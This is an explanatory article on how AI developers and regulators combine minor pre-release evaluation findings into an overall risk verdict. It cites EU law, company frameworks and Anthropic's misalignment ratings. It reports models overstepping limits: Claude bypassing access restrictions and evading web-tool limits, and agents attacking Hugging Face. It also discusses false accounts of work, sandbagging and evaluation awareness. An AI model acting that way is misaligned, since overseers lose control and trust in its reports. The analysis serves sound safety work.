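# Combining minor evaluation findings into an overall risk judgement before an AI model is released

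## What is a minor finding, and what has to be decided before release?

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test it for ways it could do harm, and they nearly always find something wrong. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many also work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools while nobody watches each step. Testers check whether a model will help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, whether it lies about its work, how it treats a user in distress, and whether it stays within its permissions.

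Many evaluation findings are minor. A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests, safeguards and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains typical examples. The model gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on questions about illegal substances. It did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in real use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released the model, perhaps rightly. But the public gets all of its faults at once, so somebody has to judge them together as well as one by one.

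### From a test to a decision

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does with them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's evaluations proxies, since nobody can put a model in every situation it will meet. A finding is a recorded evaluation result that counts against the model or against the evidence about it. A minor finding is one that the developer judges too small, on its own, to block release or require a new safeguard. The developer compares each finding with a limit, the level at which a single finding stops being minor (companies and regulators usually say "threshold").

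For the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, developers typically apply two limits in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' practice. A model crosses the first limit if its abilities could enable extreme harm if the developer released it without further protection. Such a model will not necessarily cause harm, but the developer then examines it more closely and adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, or restricting access to vetted customers. The second limit applies to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If that is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds it back.

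The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows this approach. For each dangerous ability, OpenAI works out how it could lead to severe harm, sets a measurable threshold, and promises not to deploy a model above that threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to OpenAI's announcement of that version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

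Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, a month after its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage the company asks whether "the combined protections are sufficient" for what the model can do and reach.

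An overall risk judgement is the verdict on whether all of a model's residual risks, taken together, are acceptable. It requires aggregation, which means combining several risks or pieces of evidence into one judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as underdeveloped for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

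### Why a capability score is not yet a risk

A capability score measures what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Estimating risk from a capability score therefore requires facts that no test of the model alone can supply: how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

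Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, anyone may use Fable, which has filters that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. The residual risk of the two may therefore differ, even though their underlying ability is identical.

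A high score does not necessarily stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still planned to release it.

Older industries often state their limits as risks. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI developer could set similar limits, but Koessler and colleagues advise against using risk estimates to determine decisions for now because the estimates are too unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk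 limits to help choose capability limits, then rely mainly on the latter.

That advice is sensible, but it makes findings harder to combine. The same authors warn that if a company sets its capability limits without reference to risk, those limits may correspond to different levels of risk in different fields. Two results that each fall just short of a limit may then represent very different amounts of danger.

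A failure rate is not in itself a measure of risk, and neither is a capability score. If a model fails once in 20,000 tasks, the risk depends on what happens when it fails and on exposure, which is how often people use the model in situations where it can fail. A rare fault may never appear in a product with a few hundred users, but it will appear every day in one with a hundred million.

### Three kinds of minor finding

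The most familiar kind of minor finding is a measured failure rate below the limit. Such rates can look more exact than they are because they are based on few failures. One failure in 20,000 trials, for example, is compatible with a true rate several times as high.

Developers also judge small failures by their consequences, without giving a rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". This judgement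 covers the harm done, but not how often such actions happen or what they imply about the model.

A capability just below a limit raises a different worry, that the model is close to being able to do something dangerous, even though it may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has two limits for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two limits, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it gave Opus 5.5 the same rating after finding only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across its tests.

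Mythos 5.2 followed in November and again fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites the relevant numbers from Anthropic's system card. Expert teams worked on a research scenario with the model's help, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agrees with the verdict but complains that outsiders can't tell what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because when a company states its limit in words and its results in numbers, it has to judge whether a model is "just below" the limit, and each new model can be a little closer without any single step looking decisive.

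The Frontier Model Forum's survey describes a related problem called "risk creep", in which several models each add a small amount of risk and the total grows even though none crosses a limit. A safety margin between the limit and the level of real danger would give some protection, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave one out.

The remaining kind is a weakness in the evidence itself. Nothing bad has happened and no dangerous ability has appeared, but the testers have reason to trust their results less. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's summary that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". For example, the test may have used single questions, while real users persist over many turns. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic listed this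 among the gaps in current practice in November 2026. A small design choice, such as using multiple-choice instead of open questions, may also have shifted the score.

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is the best-known weakness of this kind. The model may behave differently as a result, so the measured rate may not describe its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI found in one study that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were of some use for comparing models. But a developer who sees signs of evaluation awareness cannot assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one, or that it is lower.

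Doubt of this kind can change the overall risk judgement. With the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing ends that its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. More often, a developer notes the weakness and goes ahead with the release. A residual doubt is a known weakness in a safety argument that the developer accepts instead of removing.

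### Adding up harms and adding up evidence

Suppose a patient has a slight fever, night sweats and some weight loss. Even together, these symptoms cause only a little suffering, but they might be signs of a serious disease. A doctor would recognise that possibility by asking what could cause all three in one person, rather than by adding up the discomfort.

Minor findings allow the same two questions, and people often run them together. To add up harms, take each way in which the model fails, multiply its exposure by its failure rate and by the severity of one failure, and sum the results:

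expected harm = n₁p₁s₁ + n₂p₂s₂ + n₃p₃s₃ + …

Here n is the number of uses in which the failure could occur, p is the chance of failure in each use, and s is the severity. The sum requires a common unit for severity, which may not exist. If it does, the formula gives the expected total severity even when one fault causes several of the failures.

Evaluators can combine evidence from several findings by starting with a hypothesis, such as that the model has a hidden tendency to overstep its instructions when it expects nobody to notice. They then estimate how many times more probable each finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This number is the finding's likelihood ratio. A finding with a ratio of 3 multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 3, and a second finding with the same ratio brings the total multiplier to 9. The ratio does not measure severity, so a harmless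 oddity can be stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a damaging failure whose ratio is near 1 because sound and faulty models produce it equally often.

The multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent of each other both when the fault is present and when it is absent, and they may not be. A hidden fault would be a common cause, meaning one underlying fault that produces several findings, but more ordinary problems can be common causes too. For example, an ambiguous instruction in the test software might lead a well-meaning model both to exceed its permissions and to misreport what it did, and treating those as two separate signs of bad character would count the same evidence twice.

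Anthropic keeps the two questions apart in its assessments, at least in outline. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low and, separately, that unknown severe misalignment pervading the model's behaviour is very unlikely. The second claim is an inference about a fault that nobody has found, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case the possibility that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than it believes.

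The most common mistake is probably to assess how much harm a finding did and assume that this also settles what it shows about the model. For example, a tester records a small lie, correctly notes that it harmed nobody, and takes it no further. The lie is then not considered as evidence about the model, even though the lack of harm has no bearing on what the lie might reveal.

### An invented model with five minor findings

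The model in this table does not exist. Its failure rates are invented, and so are the limits.

| Finding | What the testers recorded | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model acts outside its permitted scope in 1 of 20,000 agent tasks | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | It partly helps with 0.4% of hazardous chemistry requests | 0.5% |
| C | It encourages a delusion in 2 of 10,000 conversations with distressed users | 5 in 10,000 |
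| D | It gives a false account of its work in 6 of 10,000 agent tasks | 10 in 10,000 |
| E | It remarks in 6% of alignment tests that it may be under test | 10% |

All five pass individually. Developers do look for these types of failure. The evaluations that OpenAI describes for its GPT‑6.2 models include tests for agents that exceed their permissions, as in A, and for models that conceal or misrepresent what kept them from finishing a task, as in D.

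A, C and D are low failure rates. B is the closest of the five to its limit and serves as the example of a capability that falls just short, although it is also a rate. It measures how often the model helps, but doesn't show whether "partly" means a textbook fact or the one step that a poisoner could not have worked out alone.

The percentages have different denominators. A and D are percentages of agent tasks, B of hazardous requests, and C of conversations with people in distress, so nobody can add them up without knowing how many of each the model will handle. At a million agent tasks a day, for example, A alone would mean about 50 oversteps daily.

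E is a third kind of finding, a reason to doubt the evidence. A model harms nobody by remarking that it may be under test, so E adds nothing to a sum of harms. But if the model acts differently when it suspects a test, the other rates may be wrong, most obviously those for A and D, and the model may suspect a test more often than it mentions it. The developer therefore has four small harms, each under its limit, and a reason to doubt the measurements, and still has to decide whether the model passes as a whole.

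## What do laws, standards and company rules say about the overall judgement?

European law already requires some AI developers to assess risks together as well as individually, but it doesn't specify how. The companies' own rules cover individual risks in much more detail than overall risk.

### The EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the clearest legal requirement for an overall judgement. Providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, must reduce the residual risk from each hazard to an acceptable level. They must also ensure that the residual risk of the whole system "is judged to be acceptable", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A provider therefore can't comply by showing only that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. ISO 14971, the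 international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a similar two-part test.

Under the article, providers should first design risks out as far as technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. These steps reduce individual risks, but the article gives no figure for an acceptable total risk and no method for working one out.

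Article 9(4) of the EU AI Act tells providers to consider the "possible interaction" between the Act's requirements when they apply them together. This doesn't cover risks that make each other worse. Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes from the overall total any risk that the provider can do nothing about, however large it is.

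The two-part test comes from the Commission's original proposal, which required that "any" residual risk and the overall residual risk be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticises that approach as unworkable and argues for amendments that would let providers consider what is reasonable and weigh costs against benefits. Legislators softened the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" but kept both parts of the test.

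High-risk systems include AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. The rules for them do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

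### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The invented model with its five minor findings is not itself a high-risk system, because it has no single purpose, but a hiring tool that a company built on it might be. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way.

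The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. Every developer that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

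Measure 4.1 of the chapter requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each of those risks. The tiers are limits based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present level. The developer must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and "the overall systemic risk", is acceptable. It must also justify why that method is good enough.

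The tiers apply to individual risks, and Measure 4.1 doesn't require any for the overall risk. Developers must reach the overall verdict by applying their criteria "to each identified systemic risk", so a company might conclude that a model passes overall whenever it passes on every risk. The wording doesn't rule out that reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to justify the overall verdict, which would then add nothing to the verdicts on individual risks.

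Developers must also leave a safety margin. According to the European Commission's text, the margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to draw out the model's full ability; and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

A margin of this kind would affect the judgement of the invented model. Finding B, partial help with hazardous chemistry, is so close to its limit that a small improvement in how users phrase their requests could bring it to that limit. Finding E, the model's remarks that it may be under test, should widen the margin for both oversteps (A) and false accounts (D). Measure 4.1 calls for a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", set separately for each risk, and has no provision for a doubt that affects several risks.

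Measure 3.4 makes combination even harder. It requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but lets them express the estimate as a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a percentage chance of a given loss in euros. A developer could follow the Code and still express one risk in words and another in money, and the two could not be added together.

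The consequences of a bad verdict are much clearer. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the developer can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary restrict the model or keep it off the market. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An official could use that report to ask how the developer dealt with several results just under their limits.

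The Code has no category for minor findings, but it requires developers to consider "near misses" when they look for risks. A near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk can also trigger a review of the developer's whole framework. These rules would cover an agent that almost caused a serious accident, but probably not a model with five unremarkable results.

### How one organisation reads the Code

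METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote a sample set of company rules based mainly on the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the Code requires some process for deciding whether aggregate risk is acceptable, but does not prescribe one.

The note gives three possible methods. A developer could set a tolerance for an outcome, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It could list particular severe outcomes to avoid. Or it could multiply the impact of a risk by its likelihood, as the American standards agency NIST suggests.

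A yearly tolerance for infrastructure damage covers all the routes to that damage together, including routes that look minor on their own, but it doesn't show how to combine a risk to the power grid with a risk to distressed users. A list of outcomes doesn't show this either. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives the size of one risk, but adding up the results for different risks requires a common unit.

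In METR's sample rules, the company holds a model back if any individual risk or the aggregate risk is unacceptable, or may soon become so. One unacceptable risk is therefore enough to block release, however good the other results are, and the aggregate risk can block release even if every individual risk is acceptable. METR says the document doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a perfect framework.

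The sample rules also allow a lighter assessment for a model that resembles an older one already found safe, provided that any small increase in capability brings no material increase in risk. The older model must have gone through a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. This should prevent a long chain in which each model gets a lighter assessment because it resembles the one before, and danger can build up in small steps.

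### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all set separate limits for each danger. The wording of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, comes closest to an overall rating.

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes in three fields: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios, or ways the outcome could happen, and tests whether the model could contribute to them. It then rates the model's risk before safeguards as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". In its framework, Meta calls this rating "our assessment of the overall risk" and reaches it "through aggregation of assessments" across scenarios.

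But this is very limited aggregation, because the worst scenario determines the rating. A model is "high" if its deployment could substantially contribute to any threat scenario. It is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of them, and Meta then considers it safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against those scenarios. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, worked in much the same way, giving a model the rating of its highest category. Under such a rule, a model that falls just short of the threshold on ten scenarios gets the same rating as one that falls just short on a single one.

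A screening test in Meta's framework illustrates the effect. Testers give the model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower" for the relevant scenarios. A model that scored 74% in every category would therefore pass, while one that scored 76% in one category and close to zero in the rest would be provisionally rated "high" and go on to harder tests. The first model might well be more useful to a criminal, because completing an attack takes several skills.

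Meta has some protection against this. Its tests are meant to detect danger well before a model could carry out a whole scenario. After adding safeguards, the company assesses the residual risk, and its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests or safeguards before approving the release. Either of them could take several near misses into account, but the framework doesn't require it.

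Meta's framework covers minor findings in its reporting rules. The company promises to disclose undesirable behaviour that its training encourages, and any known problem that could stop its safety tests from predicting what happens in real use. This gives outsiders some of the information they need for a combined judgement, but the framework doesn't explain how the disclosures should affect the rating.

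Meta has also changed the consequences of the top rating. According to Ziosi and colleagues, crossing a limit in the company's 2025 framework would trigger a result such as "do not release" or "stop development". In version 2, the measure for a "critical" rating is "Develop with Mitigations".

OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds likewise apply to one dangerous ability at a time, although its Safety Advisory Group makes a single recommendation about the model. The company's newer safety review covers the whole model, but it assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient together, which a developer could judge without combining the findings.

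Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten as version 3 in February 2026, relies on published Risk Reports. Its limits still apply to particular fields, such as CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has combined evidence within a field, for example when it raised its misalignment risk rating. Combining that rating with the one for weapons would be a further step.

Google DeepMind sets separate limits, called Critical Capability Levels, for different dangers such as cyberattacks. Its 2025 framework also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case could in principle cover a whole model, but Ziosi and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy as examples of safety cases being used only for partial or specific risks.

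### Why developers keep dangers apart

Developers have a good practical reason to set separate limits, because different threats need different safeguards. METR's sample rules pair dangerous hacking ability with identity checks on users, and dangerous chemistry or biology with the removal of hazardous material from the training data. For a model that could sabotage the company's own work, the safeguards are restricted permissions and human oversight. With a single score for all three, the company would know that something was wrong but not what to fix.

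The evidence that a safeguard works also varies by type of risk. For biological weapons, Meta gives the example of requiring safe responses to at least 80% of the questions in one test, and to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round the safeguards. In cybersecurity, defenders need the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses first, so a blanket refusal rate would be a poor measure, and Meta considers giving trusted defenders access that others don't get.

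This argument strongly supports keeping the limits separate, but it gives much less reason for skipping an overall judgement, since a company could choose safeguards for each danger and then assess all the remaining risks together. Meta itself groups loss-of-control risks by a shared weak point. It found that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it concentrates on two of them: understanding a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards.

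Separate fields also leave gaps between them. The following table is one plausible way to sort the invented model's findings.

| Finding | Code of Practice | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| A: acts outside its permitted scope | Loss of control | Loss of control, if it weakens monitoring |
| B: partly helps with hazardous chemistry | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Chemical and biological weapons |
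| C: encourages a delusion | None of the four named risks; possibly public health | Outside the framework |
| D: gives a false account of its work | Loss of control | Loss of control, if it helps the model avoid monitoring |
| E: remarks that it may be under test | Safety margin, and loss of control | Loss of control, as a sign of evaluation awareness |

Meta's framework excludes Finding C. It includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Harms that unfold gradually may fail the last test, and Meta deals with those through other company processes. These are the harms likely to grow large through repetition, so an overall verdict under this framework would not cover all of a model's risks.

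E, however, counts for more under these rules than the invented testers assumed. One of Meta's threat scenarios is that safety testing fails to predict a model's real behaviour, and Meta lists the ability to recognise tests among the possible causes. E would therefore be evidence of a danger as well as a reason to doubt A and D.

### What outside reviewers found

In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that company frameworks concentrate on individual risks and that criteria for combining them are "often absent or left implicit". One reason they give is that little research has tested whether older industries' methods for combining risks, such as weighted sums and models of how one risk affects another, work for general-purpose AI.

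The review gives several reasons why the methods might not carry over. People use the same model in very different settings, and some of its risks are much easier to quantify than others. Combining results also loses information. The harms range from financial loss and physical injury to discrimination and the erosion of trust, and may have no common measure. The review leaves open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

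Ziosi and colleagues also note that many developers estimate marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is the company's previous model or a competitor's, the comparison can hide risk creep. Meta partly avoids this problem in several of its cyber scenarios by using what people could do without frontier AI as the baseline, which doesn't change each time a company releases a model.

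Few companies clearly state how much total risk they would accept, which makes the missing method matter more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

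The criteria closest to the overall judgement concern risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is prepared to accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many of the limits depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated maximum, a developer that added up its risks would have nothing to compare the total with.

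The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas they examined. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying each other, but they have less to copy in analysis. This fits the view that some of the methods still have to be developed.

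These scores need some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI and scored companies against a framework that members of the same organisation had proposed. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company's approach differs from SaferAI's own ideas. The researchers assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. Several companies have also rewritten their rules since then. The finding about risk tolerance depends little on the scoring system, though, because a reader can check whether a company's framework states a measurable maximum level of risk.

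Vague wording has legal consequences too. California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own rules, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises to restrict a model above a measured limit, a court could recognise a breach of that promise. A court would find it much harder to recognise a breach of a rule about overall risk that the company never wrote down, and an outside auditor would have the same difficulty checking it.

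## How do published release reports get from separate findings to one verdict?

Developers mostly get from separate findings to one verdict by argument. The rules let them choose how to combine findings, and in the main release reports of 2026 they reach their verdicts in words. A verdict can also change for reasons that have little to do with the new model's own test results, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5.

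### Why Opus 5.5 got a worse rating than Opus 5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". In September it rated Opus 5.5 "low", one step worse. A reader comparing the two system cards might think testers had found something alarming in the newer model.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the boundaries it was given. It was also better than Opus 5 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

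The system card also reports unfavourable findings, including the weaker results on surveillance and the low refusal rate for malicious requests. These mainly concern people misusing the model, and Anthropic reports them separately from misalignment. The card's summary has one sentence on misalignment, which states that the overall assessment "remains" low, as set out in the August 2026 Risk Report. Opus 5.5's rating therefore comes from a document that Anthropic published more than five weeks before it released the model.

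Anthropic had raised the rating in that report because of incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose the higher rating anyway because it had become less certain.

The incidents were new evidence, at least about how well Anthropic could predict its models' behaviour, so The Next Web's conclusion that the rating changed because of uncertainty rather than new evidence seems too simple. But because the incidents didn't invalidate any particular step of the argument, Anthropic applied a kind of safety margin to the verdict as a whole.

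This was a cautious choice and probably a good one. A company that has just been surprised should trust its own reasoning less, even if it can't find the mistake. But readers can no longer derive the rating from the argument, and a company could use the same freedom to lower a rating.

It also makes sense that good test scores didn't bring the rating back to "very low". If the doubt is about whether tests reveal how a model will behave, a better score on similar tests doesn't remove it. Anthropic broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Good results on the new tests should be stronger evidence, although Anthropic acknowledges the testing still has limits.

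Outside testing couldn't settle the misalignment rating either. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic cites external testing as consistent with its verdict on AI research, but that agreement doesn't support the misalignment rating.

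### Verdicts by comparison

Anthropic rated Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low". It reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Two months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 "remain low".

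Comparisons save work, and they are fairly convincing for capabilities. If a stronger model can't help someone make a novel weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. Comparisons are less convincing for misalignment, because a less capable model can still be more deceptive or more careless. Anthropic therefore also needed to claim that Opus 5 had no new concerning properties, and its argument depends mostly on that claim.

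But checking for "new" behaviour can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each model oversteps its permissions slightly more often than the one before, the behaviour is never new, so each model passes the comparison with its predecessor.

Anthropic sometimes reports that risk has changed even though the rating has not. It described Claude Sonnet 5 as posing "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Similarly, thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes that model's rating as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. These remarks are useful because a reader who saw only the label might conclude that nothing had changed.

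The following table shows how the misalignment rating developed over twelve weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Model or report | Rating | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low | Less capable than Anthropic's larger models, though riskier than earlier Sonnets |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low | No more capable than Fable 5, and no new concerning properties |
| 14 August | Risk Report | Low | Greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents |
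| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | The August report |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low | The August report |

Mistakes in these verbal ratings can also be hard to notice. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) at first rated alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, then corrected the summary on 25 June. This was presumably a drafting slip, but only readers who checked the body could have noticed it because "low" was just as plausible, although the difference between the same two ratings was news two months later.

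### How Anthropic judges the pathways to catastrophe

The argument behind these ratings has developed over a series of risk reports. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) examined the model's capabilities and behaviour, along with the formal and informal safeguards that limited it, and concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that could contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6 uses nearly the same words, introduced by "We argue that".

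Published release reports argue from separate findings to one verdict. They divide misalignment into pathways, which are particular ways a model's actions could lead to a catastrophe. In one pathway, diffuse sandbagging, a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, for example in safety research, so that no single result looks suspicious. The Anthropic report of February 2026 assesses eight named pathways under the heading "Overall assessment of risk".

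In August, Anthropic built its case from eight claims, which it then applied to the pathways:

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
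| 5. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The list of threats is good enough | Yes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

The structure is sensible. A catastrophe from pervasive misalignment would require a model to have the fault and the safeguards to fail, so a weak claim about safeguards (6) can lean on a strong claim about the fault (3). As a formula:

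P(catastrophe) = P(fault) × P(safeguards fail, given the fault)

Anthropic's claims contain words instead of numbers, and that matters for the result. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards fail 30% of the time. This gives a 0.6% chance of catastrophe. Another might choose 5% and 45%, which gives 2.25%, nearly four times as much. Both readings are reasonable English, and nothing in the wording of the two claims favours either. (All four percentages are invented.)

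The condition in the formula matters too, because a model with a hidden, pervasive fault may be good at getting round safeguards. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it is less confident about mitigation for pervasive misalignment than for milder types. Its approach accounts for this interaction between faults and safeguards, which a list of separate scores would miss.

Claim 3 also shows how several pieces of evidence become one judgement. Anthropic supports it in four ways:

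- Experience with earlier models makes such a fault "unlikely".
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training that the current models actually received makes it "somewhat unlikely" again.
- The alignment assessment of the current models makes it "unlikely".

From these four judgements, Anthropic concludes that the fault is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any one of them. This can be valid, because if each line of evidence halved the odds of a fault and all four were independent, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth of their starting value. But earlier and current models probably went through similar tests. If a model can recognise those tests, the evidence from both may be wrong for the same reason, and the four lines together would reduce the odds by less.

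The last step is to combine the pathways into a total risk. Even if every pathway is very unlikely, the total risk may not be very low, particularly with eight pathways. The total also leaves out any pathway that nobody thought of, so it depends heavily on claim 7. Anthropic reaches its overall assessment after discussing the pathways, the limitations and some considerations outside the scope of the argument. It therefore argues for the total from stated premises, which is better than only asserting it, but nobody could recalculate the total after changing one premise.

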